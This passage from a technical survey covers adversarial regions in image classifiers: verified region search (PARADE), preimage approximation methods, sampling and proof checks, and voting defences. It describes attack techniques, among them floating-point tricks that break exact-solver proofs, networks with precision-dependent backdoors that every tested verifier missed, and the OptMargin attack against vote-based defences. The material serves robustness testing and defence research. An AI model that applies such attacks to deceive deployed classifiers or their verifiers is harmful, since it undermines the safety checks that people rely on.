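MaRVeL took 34 minutes per input on average, about 20 times as long as the older methods. Its largest network had 4,368 neurons, compared with about 62,000 for PARADE's. But growing a box has two practical advantages. The early boxes are small, so the verifier's bounds are tight from the start. A tester who runs out of time also still has the last box that passed, whereas PARADE has no proved box until its final round.

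Hamdi and Ghanem (2019), in *Towards Analyzing Semantic Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, grow regions of camera angles. They render 3D models of 100 everyday objects from different directions and record the score an ImageNet classifier gives the right class. They start from a tiny box of horizontal and vertical angles and use gradient steps to move its sides so that the score stays high inside the box and falls just outside it. To find adversarial regions, they replace the score f with 1 − f and run the same procedure. The robust regions they found covered an average of 17% of the possible views for ResNet50 but only 8% for InceptionV3, which is more accurate on ordinary photographs.

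This approach works on full-size classifiers because it proves nothing about the box. It requires only a good average score over the box, which it estimates from the corners alone, so a box can qualify even if some views inside it behave differently. In the paper's own maps, for example, InceptionV3 had pockets of failure in the middle of regions where it was otherwise confident. Dimitrov and colleagues found a similar problem in regions that they had checked only by sampling. A box found this way is therefore best treated as a candidate for a proper check. The method is also impractical for pixel changes, because the number of corners doubles with each parameter, from 4 for two angles to 256 for eight parameters.

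### What verifiers can handle now

Dimitrov and colleagues published PARADE in 2022 and named scale as its main practical limit. Their large six-layer CIFAR-10 network was among the biggest that verifiers could handle with reasonable precision, and ImageNet classifiers were too large. The team expected PARADE to benefit directly from better verifiers.

Verifiers have improved considerably since then. α,β-CROWN, a descendant of CROWN, won an annual competition that tests verifiers on the same problems in both 2025 and 2026. It can avoid the failure in the one-pixel example in two ways. It can give the ReLU's lower line whatever slope produces the best final bound, instead of choosing between a ≥ 0 and a ≥ u. A slope of one half gives a ≥ x − ½ and B(x) = 0.25, which is the true minimum. It can also split the problem into two cases, with the unit on or off, and bound each separately. Both techniques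 run on graphics processors, which is much of the reason they work on larger networks.

The runner-up in the 2026 neural network verification competition was vibecheck. A team at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding tool, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition included image classifiers.

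| Network | Images | Parameters | Problems | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | ImageNet | 138 million | 18 | 6 hours in total |
| ResNet | TinyImageNet, 64 × 64 originals | 3.6 million | 200 | 100 s each |
| Two ResNets | CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 100 s each |
| Two vision transformers | CIFAR-10 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 100 s each |

Teams attempted the networks on this list but did not necessarily solve every problem. Some of the VGG16 problems change a single pixel, while others change all 150,528 input values (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). A box in which one pixel can vary is far easier to prove than one in which every value can vary, so a tester working at this scale should begin with a region that varies only a few pixels.

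Transformers remain much harder to verify. To make verification feasible, the α,β-CROWN team reduced the vision transformers to two or three layers, with roughly a thousandth of the parameters of a standard one. They also removed images that a simple linear bound could verify, so verification looks somewhat harder on this benchmark than it would on randomly selected images.

PARADE can use the same programs to check its boxes, but it must run the verifier in every round. If each run on the TinyImageNet network took the full 100 seconds, 30 rounds would take 50 minutes, which is slow but practical.

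PARADE needs one linear bound for the whole box, but a verifier that splits into cases produces a different bound for each case. A tester can use the bound computed without splitting to decide where to trim, and run the full verifier only to check whether the current box already passes. PARADE would then often stop earlier, with a larger box.

The choice of verifier also affects what the tester can claim. NNV, which took part in both years, can handle larger networks by estimating from samples, but Kaulen and colleagues note that this option gives only probabilistic guarantees. A box that passes may well be adversarial throughout, but it lacks the formal proof that Dimitrov and colleagues require.

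## Covering the whole set of failures with many regions

A single adversarial region, however large, may contain only a small part of a model's failures. Someone repairing the model or deciding when not to rely on it needs to know where all the failures are and how much of the input space they fill.

These failures form a preimage, the set of all inputs that a network maps to a given set of outputs. Let C be the set of inputs under study, such as the ε-ball around x₀. Counting ties as failures, the preimage of the wrong label t is

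{x in C : m(x) ≥ 0}.

The two-coordinate model from the earlier examples misclassifies everything beyond the line 3x₁ + 4x₂ = 10 and everything in a disc of radius 0.3 around (−1.5, 0). If C is the square in which both coordinates run from −2.5 to 2.5, the preimage is a triangle of area 2.34 in one corner and the disc, whose area is 0.28. Together they fill 10.5% of the square. The largest box that fits in the triangle has half the triangle's area, so no single box can cover more than 45% of the failures.

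The aim of computing a preimage in *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is to minimise the difference in volume between the approximation and the true preimage. This is not robust optimisation, because it involves no choice of centre and no worst case. Thin boxes can cover 90% of the failures even if no box has a useful radius, and the best centre may lie in a region that contains hardly any of the failures.

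### Why an exact answer is out of reach

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, give a simple exact method. They ask a verifier whether a box contains any input that fails and whether it contains any that does not. If both answers are yes, they cut the box in half and ask again about each half. The search ends when every box contains either only failures or none. In their worked example, a toy network with two inputs fails on 8,951 of the 10,201 points of a grid, or 87.7%.

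The method is very slow. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), exact counts took 196 and 234 minutes for two networks with only two inputs and 64 hidden units.

Computing the preimage, the set of all failing inputs, is #P-hard. Solving an NP problem means deciding whether a solution exists, whereas solving a #P problem means counting the solutions. An earlier proof that finding one failure is NP-complete works by turning a logical formula into a network. Marzari and colleagues show that each way of making the formula true corresponds to exactly one failing input, so counting the failures also counts the formula's solutions. Computing the preimage is at least as hard as counting the failures, because anyone who can list them all can count them.

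Even a rough count of the failures is hard to compute in the worst case. An efficient deterministic method that was always right to within a constant factor would imply P = NP, because it would have to distinguish zero failures from one. Random sampling can estimate the failing share of C to within about a percentage point, but it doesn't show where the failures are.

### Polytopes with a proof

PARADE trims a box until the verifier's linear bound B(x) is positive everywhere in it. PREMAP2, the method in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025), uses the same kind of bound but keeps the part of the box where B(x) ≥ 0, which is a polytope, and continues working on the rest.

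1. Compute linear bounds on the margin over C. The points where the lower bound is at least zero form an inner polytope, which lies inside the preimage. The points where the upper bound is at least zero form an outer polytope, which contains the preimage.
2. Use random samples to estimate how far the polytope's volume differs from the preimage's. Once C is in several parts, pick the part with the largest difference.
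3. Choose a ReLU and split that part into the inputs that switch it on and those that switch it off.
4. Compute new bounds for both halves, adjusting the slopes of the ReLUs' lower lines to make the inner polytope as large as possible, or the outer one as small as possible.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the inner polytopes cover, say, 90% of the preimage, or the outer ones have at most 110% of its volume.

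Keeping partial results makes loose bounds useful. In the earlier one-pixel example, the bound B(x) = 0.75 − x proves that the interval from 0 to 0.75 is adversarial, although it can't prove this for the whole interval from 0 to 1. Splitting the whole interval at x = ½ settles the rest.

Every point in an inner polytope is certain to be in the preimage, but the 90% is an estimate from samples. With 2,000 samples, its confidence interval was less than one percentage point wide on most tasks.

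Outer polytopes are useful for ruling out failures, since no failure can lie outside them. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) describes a method that computes only outer bounds but works on networks with 167,000 neurons and on inputs with 8,112 dimensions.

Björklund and colleagues tested PREMAP2 on 32 × 32 photographs of traffic signs. They let the pixels in a patch of between 3 × 3 and 6 × 6 take any colour and kept the others fixed, leaving 27 to 108 values free. Within ten minutes on one graphics card, the inner polytopes reached the 90% target in 85% of cases for a fully connected network and 70% for a convolutional one. With the original PREMAP, they reached it in 50% and 36% of cases. Much of the improvement came from a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split. PREMAP splits one that divides the samples evenly, while PREMAP2 favours those whose straight-line approximation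 loses the most precision.

The preimage in these patch tests was the set of correctly classified inputs. The space outside its inner polytopes contains failures mixed with undecided inputs. Everything outside its outer polytopes is certain to fail, but the 110% target is too lenient to be much use here. If at least 91% of the possible patches leave the label correct, all of C already meets the target and the method locates no failures. A tester who wants the failures should compute the preimage of the wrong label directly.

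Splitting on ReLUs can work less well than halving input ranges. On Dubins Rejoin, a small aerospace control task, PREMAP2 covered less than half of the preimage in ten minutes by splitting on ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues had covered 75% in about three minutes by halving input ranges.

### Boxes learned from samples

*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2026) presents RF-ProVe, a method that gives up certainty to run faster and produce fewer regions. It needs only the network's outputs.

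1. Draw 20,000 random inputs from C and record which of them are in the preimage.
2. Train many randomised decision trees on resampled versions of these data. Each tree asks up to five questions in a row, and each of its leaves is a box.
3. Keep the leaves whose training samples are all in the preimage.
4. Draw n new samples from each of these boxes and discard the box if any sample is outside the preimage.
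5. Estimate from fresh samples how much of the preimage the accepted boxes cover, and continue with the next tree until they reach the target.

The number n follows from a short calculation. If less than a share R of a box is in the preimage, the chance that n random samples all fall in the preimage is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ = δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R.

With R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is 1,379, so a box that is less than 99.5% adversarial has at most a 0.1% chance of passing.

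This guarantee holds for each box separately. To keep the chance of any wrong acceptance among 1,000 boxes at one in a thousand, the tester needs about 2,760 samples per box. RF-ProVe also skips step 4 when a box already contains n training samples. The tester should still draw new ones, because the formula assumes that the samples did not influence the choice of box, but the tree chose the box because its training samples contained no exceptions.

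Marzari and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee as well. Suppose the preimage can be cut into boxes whose sides are all at least k times the tree's finest division, which they take to be 1/32 of each range for trees of depth five. With enough training samples, the accepted boxes then very probably cover at least

((k − 2)/k)ᴺ

of the preimage, where N is the number of inputs. Fitting a box to the grid can cost up to one division at each end of each side, which explains the 2. For k = 10, the guarantee is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five and 0.1% with thirty. "Enough" samples is also a demanding condition. Even with two inputs, the theorem needs over 1.4 million at the values of R and δ above, and the experiments used 20,000. Their coverage figures therefore depend on the estimates in step 5, not on the theorem.

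The experiments compared RF-ProVe with the original PREMAP and with ε-ProVe, an earlier sampling method from Marzari and colleagues that keeps splitting C in half until all the samples in each part give the same result. The networks control simulated aircraft and vehicles and have fewer than 15 inputs. Each preimage is the set of states in which the network takes a particular action. The cells show the number of regions, the coverage and the time.

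| Task | Target | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 90% | 15, 90.8%, 13 s | 122, 90.5%, 0.7 s | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s |
| Cartpole | 75% | 66, 75.5%, 32 s | 72, 76.5%, 2 s | 22, 76.8%, 4.5 s |
| Lunar Lander | 75% | 97, 75.1%, 85 s | 440, 76.5%, 12 s | 42, 75.6%, 59 s |
| Dubins Rejoin | 90% | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

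RF-ProVe needed the fewest regions, or tied for the fewest, on every task, though its boxes, unlike PREMAP's polytopes, are allowed to overlap. PREMAP's regions lie entirely inside the preimage, while up to 0.3% of the volume of RF-ProVe's boxes lay outside it. Without step 4, that share rose to about 3.5% on the two hardest tasks.

A tester who needs proof can still use trees to propose the boxes. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) passes each proposed box to the verifier CROWN. New trees then split the boxes that CROWN can't prove entirely safe or entirely unsafe, starting with the one most likely to contain a noisy input. On nine collision-avoidance networks with five inputs, this left 1.5% to 7.6% of the probability undecided after one to six minutes. On rocket-landing networks with nine inputs, it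 left 8% to 65% undecided. Some of that difference comes from the settings, since the rocket tests ignored any box with a probability below 0.001, compared with 0.00001 in the collision-avoidance tests.

### Training on regions instead of points

*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) directly tests whether a developer can learn anything from regions that they couldn't learn from a list of adversarial points. The paper's certificates are small networks that mark each state of a control system, such as a pendulum's angle and speed, as safe or not. A certificate is valid if every state it marks safe is within the safety limits and leads to another state marked safe. A failure is a state marked safe that breaks either condition.

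Training alternates between finding failures and adjusting the certificate to remove them. When the search finds no more failures, an exact mixed-integer verifier checks the whole certificate, and training resumes if the verifier finds one. An existing method searches for failures with PGD. Clement and colleagues instead use randomised trees, as RF-ProVe does, to enumerate boxes of failures, and draw training samples from the boxes.

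These boxes only need to cover the failures. The program checks each sample against the two conditions before using it in training, so including harmless states in a box wastes some samples but does not introduce errors into the training. Missing a failure is worse, because training may leave it uncorrected until the verifier finds it. PARADE's boxes, by contrast, must contain only failures.

The table gives averages over three random starts. The certified share is the proportion of truly safe states that the final certificate marks as safe, estimated from 100,000 simulated states. The last column shows the time for the final exact check.

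| Task (inputs) | Certified share: PGD, regions | Total time: PGD, regions | Final check: PGD, regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum (2) | 96.9%, 97.4% | 219 s, 108 s | 4.2 s, 2.6 s |
| Unicycle (3) | 94.3%, 94.6% | 5,793 s, 1,287 s | 77 s, 52 s |
| Cart Pole (4) | 45.9%, 45.0% | 8,326 s, 1,970 s | 22 s, 5 s |
| RoboRacer (4) | none, 61.6% | timed out, 1,729 s | none, 9 s |
| Robot Arm (6) | 49.0%, 69.9% | 7,955 s, 1,732 s | 47 s, 70 s |

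Using regions clearly increased the certified share on Robot Arm and produced a certificate on RoboRacer, where PGD produced none. The other differences in certified share are within the variation between runs. Clement and colleagues attribute the slightly smaller share on Cart Pole to the failures' curved boundaries, which boxes fit poorly. They suggest that the final check on Robot Arm took longer because it covered a much larger certified region.

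Training with regions was faster on every task, but less reliably than the averages suggest. The standard deviation of the PGD times was 6,569 seconds on Unicycle and 10,340 seconds on Robot Arm. With three runs, standard deviations that large mean at least one run on each task exceeded the stated limit of 9,000 seconds, so a single slow run may account for much of the gap.

A further test replaced the boxes with uniform random samples from the whole state space. On Pendulum, this took 1,934 training steps on average, compared with 1,563 for regions. On Robot Arm, random sampling produced no valid certificate in 5,000 steps, while regions needed about 2,130. So the benefit comes from knowing where the failures are, not just from having more varied samples than PGD provides.

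RoboRacer is a one-tenth-scale car that has to avoid obstacles. Clement and colleagues used its certificate to filter steering commands. If a planned command would lead to a state not marked safe, a backup controller steers towards the middle of the free space, and the car brakes if the predicted state is already outside the certified set. In five simulated runs with random obstacles and disturbances, the ordinary controller crashed every time and the backup controller alone crashed four times. The filtered car never crashed, and the filter intervened 58% of the time on average. A real car with the same filter then passed six obstacles on a track it had not driven before. These trials did not include a PGD-trained certificate for comparison, so they are stronger evidence for the filter than for training on regions.

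### How the cost grows with dimension

Halving each input's range gives 4 boxes for two inputs, 512 for nine and about 10²³⁶ for a 28 × 28 image. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method is still subject to this growth in the worst case. RF-ProVe kept its coverage above 75% and its error below 5% on synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs. Its developers did not try it on image classifiers, arguing that boxes of pixel values mean little for safety analysis.

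Splitting on ReLUs avoids having to split the range of every input dimension in half. The computation required depends on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within C, and this number rises with the perturbation budget ε. Zhang and colleagues allowed every pixel of an MNIST image to change and tried to cover 75% of the correctly classified inputs. At ε = 0.06 they needed two polytopes and three seconds. At 0.07, 0.08 and 0.09 they needed 40, 290 and 563 polytopes, and the time rose to six minutes.

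Rarity is a bigger obstacle when looking for adversarial regions. On the eight-layer MNIST network, the median region that PARADE found held 10¹²¹ images, but the ε-cube around each clean input holds at least 10⁸⁴⁶. A random sample from the cube would practically never land in such a region, so RF-ProVe would have no failures to learn from. PREMAP2 stops working on any part of C where none of its samples fall in the preimage. PGD finds these failures because it follows the gradient.

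The tester can combine the two by running a point attack and then choosing a smaller C. PARADE's starting box, fitted around thousands of adversarial points, is a natural choice if random samples from it include some failures. The tester can also let only a few values vary, such as the pixels of a small patch or the angle of a rotation. In either case, the tester should report that a figure such as "90% of failures covered" applies only to the chosen C.

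## Checking a claimed region and measuring its size

RF-ProVe accepts a box if about a thousand random inputs from it are all failures, while PARADE accepts one only if a verifier proves that every input in it is a failure. A paper might call either result an adversarial region, so anyone judging such a claim should first find out which check the paper used.

An exception is an input inside the claimed region that the model does not label as t. The table ranks four checks from weakest to strongest.

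| Check | If the region doesn't pass | If the region passes |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | It contains an exception | Exceptions probably fill little of its volume |
| Attack inside the region | It contains an exception | That attack could not find an exception |
| Exact solver | It contains an exception | It contains none, barring numerical errors |
| Verifier's bounds | Unknown, as the bounds may be too loose | It contains none, with some slack for numerical errors |

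*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) calls a verification method sound if every claim it accepts is true, and complete if it accepts every true claim. Sampling and attacks are complete but not sound, because they never reject a genuine region but may accept a false one. A verifier with loose bounds is sound but not complete, and an exact solver is meant to be both.

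### What random samples can rule out

The formula behind RF-ProVe's sample size can also be used to bound the share of exceptions for a given number of samples. If n random samples contain no exception, a tester can say with 95% confidence that exceptions fill less than about 3/n of the region, which is 0.3% for 1,000 samples. *Missing data as data* credits this rule of three to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. Medical researchers apply it to side effects that nobody in a trial had, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* cautions that seeing none does not show that the treatment can't cause them.

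Exceptions that make up only 0.3% of a region can still fill a whole corner of it. If a region has three dimensions, such as rotation, scaling and brightness, a corner with sides a tenth as long as the region's holds 0.1³ = 0.1% of the volume. Even if every point in that corner is an exception, 1,000 random samples will all miss it 37% of the time. With more dimensions, sampling can miss much larger corners. In a box of 784 pixels, a corner with sides 99% as long as the box's holds only 0.04% of the volume.

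### Average success and worst-case success

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is an attack that aims for a high average and makes no promise about the worst case. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it because ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working when the camera angle or the lighting changed. The attacker chooses a distribution T of random transformations and solves

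maximise over x the average over t from T of [ log P(target | t(x)) − λ · d(t(x), t(x₀)) ].

P is the probability the model assigns to the target class, d is a distance that roughly matches perceived colour differences, and λ sets the weight given to that distance. Each gradient step samples new transformations and uses the gradient averaged over them.

Region search uses the minimum over disturbances, whereas EOT uses the average, so EOT can give a higher score to a candidate that sometimes fails. Suppose one candidate gives the target a probability of 0.99 under nine of ten transformations and 0.01 under the tenth, while another gives it 0.6 under all ten. The average log-probability is −0.47 for the first and −0.51 for the second, so EOT scores the first higher, although only the second works under every transformation.

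Athalye and colleagues also measured success by sampling. They attacked 1,000 ImageNet photographs with random target classes and tested each adversarial image under 1,000 random transformations. On average, the model classified the transformed images as the target class 96.4% of the time. For 200 textures on simulated 3D objects, the average was 83.4%, though some textures scored much lower.

The paper's opening picture shows a 3D-printed turtle designed "to classify as a rifle at every viewpoint". Of 100 photographs taken from many angles, the model classified 82 as a rifle, 16 as another wrong class and 2 as a turtle. The physical attack was very successful, but the set of viewpoints is not an adversarial region for the target "rifle", or even for wrong answers in general.

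Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards A Unified Min-Max Framework for Adversarial Exploration and Robustness*, partly optimise for the worst case. They group transformations into kinds, such as rotations and lighting changes, and give more weight to the kinds under which the attack does worst. They still average within each kind, so the attack may fail at particular rotation angles.

Dimitrov and colleagues tested whether a region with a high average success rate can contain parts where the attack mostly fails. They adapted EOT to search for boxes of transformations with three parameters, using gradient steps to make each box large while keeping the success rate of random samples high. The success rate averaged 95.5% over 24 boxes. They then checked a small subregion in a corner of each box. The success rate was below 50% in 14 of these subregions, including 9 where it was zero.

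These numbers are compatible, because a success rate of 95.5% means the attack fails in 4.5% of the volume. In three dimensions, that is enough to fill a corner with sides more than a third as long as the box's. The corners also show that the failures cluster, which matters because real disturbances are seldom spread evenly over a box. A fixed camera that always sees an object from the same angle and distance could stay in a corner where the attack fails, so an attack with a 95% average would never work on it.

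### Looking for exceptions with an attack

An attack reaches corners far more easily than random sampling does. On a linear model that weights all 784 pixels equally, the worst of 1,000 random samples from an L∞ box typically lowers the margin only about 7% as much as the worst corner does, and a single gradient-sign step can reach that corner.

In an early test on one MNIST image, Dimitrov and colleagues drew 100,000 random samples from a starting box and found no counterexamples. They then found the worst point they could and sampled along a line from it to the far side of the box, which produced 4,601 counterexamples. That count may include points flagged only because the verifier's bounds were loose.

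The attack should search exactly the claimed region, with the same limits and treatment of pixels outside the valid range. It should also differ from the inner search used to produce the region, since that search may miss the same worst neighbours again. For a box, random corners are useful starting points alongside the centre.

A tester can sometimes avoid the uncertainty of an attack by checking every image in the region that a file can store. If only 12 colour values can vary, with three possible levels each, there are 3¹² = 531,441 such images, and the tester can run the model on all of them. This determines whether the claim holds for stored images, but it doesn't test the unrounded inputs between them.

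### When the proof and the program disagree

Exact solvers and verifiers usually analyse a network as a function of real numbers. But the program that runs the network uses floating-point numbers, which keep a limited number of digits, so it rounds after almost every operation. The order of operations can then change the result. Szász and colleagues point out that in standard double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ can give 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1.

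*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) used rounding errors to construct counterexamples to robustness results from MIPVerify, the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues, on small image classifiers.

1. They dimmed a correctly classified image until MIPVerify could only just show that no adversarial point existed within the budget.
2. They used the solver to find the input within the budget where the correct label had the smallest lead.
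3. They made tiny random changes to that input, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel value, and kept those that reduced the lead further, until rounding errors changed the label.

Jia and Rinard tested 64 images with five ways of computing the same network in the software library PyTorch. They found adversarial points that should not have existed in 82 of the 320 cases. One fast convolution routine with larger rounding errors accounted for 32 of those 82. A claim about a region can therefore be true on one computer and false on another, even with identical weights.

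An exact region search routinely produces such near-ties, because the nearest region of a given radius normally touches the decision boundary. Requiring a positive margin throughout the region makes rounding much less likely to matter. It does not rule this out, and Jia and Rinard warn against treating any such threshold as a guarantee. In their hardest successful case, they overcame a lead of 0.00032.

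Loose bounds give some accidental protection against rounding errors, so the table ranks a verifier's proof above an exact solver's. The verifier CROWN proved 29 of Jia and Rinard's 32 original MNIST images robust but none of the dimmed versions, whereas MIPVerify accepted all the dimmed ones. Some verifiers also allow for rounding explicitly. Jia and Rinard list DeepPoly, which PARADE mainly uses, as one of these, but its allowance covers only implementations that compute each weighted sum directly.

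Allowing for rounding in the mathematical model does not cover everything the program might do. Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden backdoors that change the network's behaviour depending on the precision or order of the computer's operations. Every verifier they tested missed the backdoors. This matters mainly when the model comes from someone the tester doesn't trust. Testers can instead verify the program's code directly, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that general software verifiers do not scale well to large networks.

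One precaution that takes little computation is to run an attack inside the proved region on the program that people will actually use. Finding a point that violates the proved claim would reveal a rounding problem or a mistake in the proof.

### Why the number of images misleads

Papers on PARADE report the size of a region as a number of images. For a box of pixel changes, this means counting the levels from 0 to 255 that each pixel value can take and multiplying the counts. *Generating provably robust adversarial examples* (Dimitrov, 2022) also colours each pixel by its count, which is more informative because it shows where the region is wide.

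The product depends heavily on how many colour values an image has. On the large CIFAR-10 network, the median region holds 10⁵⁷³ images. Spread over 3072 colour values, that is a geometric mean of only 10^(573/3072), or about 1.5 levels per value. The budget of 0.008 lets each value move by two levels in either direction, so a full box would hold 5³⁰⁷², or about 10²¹⁴⁷, images if no value started too close to its minimum or maximum.

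Applying the same calculation to all five networks changes their order. The lower number in the last column is for pixel values that start at 0 or 255 and so can move in only one direction.

| Network | Median size | Geometric mean, levels per value | Levels within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8 layers of 200 units | 10¹²¹ | 1.4 | 12 to 23 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 10⁴⁹⁴ | 4.3 | 31 to 61 |
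| MNIST, large convolutional | 10¹³⁷ | 1.5 | 13 to 25 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 10⁴⁸⁶ | 1.4 | 2 to 3 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 10⁵⁷³ | 1.5 | 3 to 5 |

The small MNIST network has the widest regions by far, although its median count is lower than that of the large CIFAR-10 network. The first and fourth networks have the same mean width, but that width is a much larger fraction of the budget on CIFAR-10.

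A region can contain a huge number of images and still have a very small guaranteed radius. In any box of 10⁵⁷³ CIFAR-10 images, at most 1,903 of the 3,072 values can have two or more levels, because 2¹⁹⁰³ is already about 10⁵⁷³. At least 1,169 values therefore have a single level, so their intervals are less than two levels wide and the guaranteed L∞ radius is less than 1/255.

The number of images in a region is very uncertain for rotations and other transformations. For scaling, rotation and brightness changes on CIFAR-10, Dimitrov gives a median size between 10⁵¹³ and 10²¹⁸⁷ images.

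### What to report

Someone who claims to have found an adversarial region should report:

- the norm or shape, the target class, and whether the region includes pixel values outside the valid range;
- the distance from the clean input to the centre, and whether the budget applies to the centre alone or to the whole region;
- the smallest and median widths, in pixel levels or in units of the transformation. For a box, half the smallest width is the guaranteed L∞ radius around its midpoint;
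- the share of the budget, meaning each width divided by the widest range that the budget allows for that value. The median share is a good summary;
- the type of evidence. For samples, this includes their number and distribution; for an attack, its steps and restarts; for a proof, the verifier, the smallest margin it proved and any allowance for rounding;
- the number of attempts, including those that found nothing, and any minimum size for counting a region as a success.

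## Regions against noise and neighbourhood-voting defences

Soon after researchers discovered adversarial images, sceptics suggested that the images were isolated points that only a guided search would reach. Tabacof and Valle (2015) tested this in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* by adding random noise to adversarial images and counting how many kept the wrong label.

They attacked a logistic regression and a convolutional network for MNIST digits, and OverFeat, a network for ImageNet photographs. For each model they made 125 adversarial images, then added 100 random samples of noise to each image and its original at every noise level. One kind of noise was Gaussian, with between 1/32 and 32 times the variance of the attack's pixel changes. The other drew its values from those pixel changes, which include more extreme values than Gaussian noise of the same variance.

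The Gaussian noise needed a much higher variance than the attack's changes to push the images out of their adversarial regions completely, especially on ImageNet. Adversarial images were therefore not isolated, but they were less stable than the originals. Individual images varied widely, and on ImageNet an image usually kept its label in nearly all of the 100 samples or in nearly none. The noise with extreme values changed more labels than the Gaussian noise on ImageNet, but the two had similar effects on MNIST.

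An adversarial image's survival under random noise is only weak evidence that every nearby point is adversarial, because the noise seldom points in the direction that changes the label soonest. In a linear model with 146,523 inputs, as many as OverFeat has, typically only about 1/383 of the noise's length lies along that direction. If an attack has gone past the decision boundary by 1% of its length, random noise as long as the whole attack would almost never restore the right label, but a disturbance pointing straight back at the boundary could do so with 1% of that length. This also explains why clean images tolerate so much random noise, and Tabacof and Valle point out that this tolerance does not imply robustness to adversarial examples.

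### Taking a vote around the input

Cao and Gong (2017), in *Mitigating Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks via Region-based Classification*, based a defence on the difference in stability. Their method draws 1,000 random points from an L∞ box around the input, runs an ordinary network on each and returns the most common label. They chose the largest box radius that did not reduce accuracy on clean validation images, r = 0.3 for MNIST and r = 0.02 for CIFAR-10.

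Cao and Gong explain that the vote works because adversarial examples lie close to the decision boundary, but closeness alone isn't enough. If the boundary is flat, more than half of a box centred on a point just past it lies on the wrong side, so the vote returns the wrong label. The vote corrects the label only where the boundary curves around the adversarial inputs so that most of the box lies in the correct class.

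The earlier two-coordinate model, which misclassifies a disc of radius 0.3 around (−1.5, 0), shows the effect. A point attack stops at (−1.2, 0), on the edge of the disc. With r = 0.3, 61% of the box around that point gets the right label, so the vote gives the right label. Around the centre of the disc, only 21% of the box gets the right label, so the vote gives the wrong one.

Real adversarial points often seem to lie in such places. Cao and Gong took an image of a 0 and used three attacks by Carlini and Wagner to get it classified as each of the other digits. For most of the resulting adversarial examples, the classifier still labelled the majority of 10,000 random points in the surrounding box as 0.

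The vote kept accuracy on clean images at 99.4% for MNIST and 90.1% for CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's targeted L2 attack always succeeded against the ordinary networks, but against the vote it succeeded in only 0.2% of cases on MNIST and 2.6% on CIFAR-10. Attacks that made larger changes succeeded more often. JSMA, which changes a limited number of pixels, succeeded in 53% of cases on MNIST and 78% on CIFAR-10.

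These attacks did not account for the vote. Cao and Gong also tried moving adversarial images further in the same direction, which raised the best success rate to 64% on MNIST, at twice the original distortion, and 85% on CIFAR-10, at 2.8 times. Some images moved too far and ended up in a third class. Carlini and Wagner's high-confidence attack reached 100% with about 70% more distortion on MNIST and twice the distortion on CIFAR-10, though some digits no longer looked like their original class. When any wrong label counted as a success, the best of several L2 attacks always succeeded, with 17% more distortion on MNIST and 73% more on CIFAR-10.

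### OptMargin's reply

Cao and Gong had suggested searching for adversarial examples that tolerate random noise. He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, did so with an attack called OptMargin, which solves

minimise ‖x − x₀‖² + c · [ sum over i = 1 to 20 of max(−m(x + vᵢ), 0) ],

where m is the margin for an untargeted attack. One of the disturbances vᵢ is zero. The other 19 have equal length and point in random directions at right angles to one another. This resembles one master problem from the exact search, but gradient descent solves it, and no adversarial problem follows to add a worse disturbance to the list.

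The table gives the accuracy of normally trained networks on 100 test images, with and without a vote over 100 samples.

| Images | MNIST, no vote | MNIST, vote | CIFAR-10, no vote | CIFAR-10, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99% | 99% | 96% | 93% |
| Carlini and Wagner, L2 | 0% | 95% | 0% | 71% |
| OptMargin | 0% | 1% | 0% | 5% |

OptMargin needed 2.2 times as much distortion as Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack on MNIST, but only 37% more on CIFAR-10. The high-confidence attack needed still more, about 1.4 times as much as OptMargin on MNIST and 2.5 times as much on CIFAR-10. Searching for a point that tolerates small perturbations therefore took less distortion than requiring a large margin. However, He et al. tested only one high-confidence setting, and they note that a lower one would reduce both distortion and robustness.

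They also found that examining only a small neighbourhood can be misleading. From each image they moved outwards in at least 1,000 random directions until the label changed, recording the distance and the new label. OptMargin images often kept their wrong label beyond the distance that the vote covers, but they were still less robust to random noise than clean images. A small neural network trained on the distances and labels could distinguish OptMargin images from clean ones with at least 90.4% accuracy on MNIST and 96.4% on CIFAR-10.

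This detector worked well only when its training data included OptMargin images. On MNIST, a version trained on images from Carlini and Wagner's ordinary attack missed 74% of OptMargin images. He et al. leave open whether a better attack could produce images whose wider surroundings resemble those of a clean image.

### Randomised smoothing

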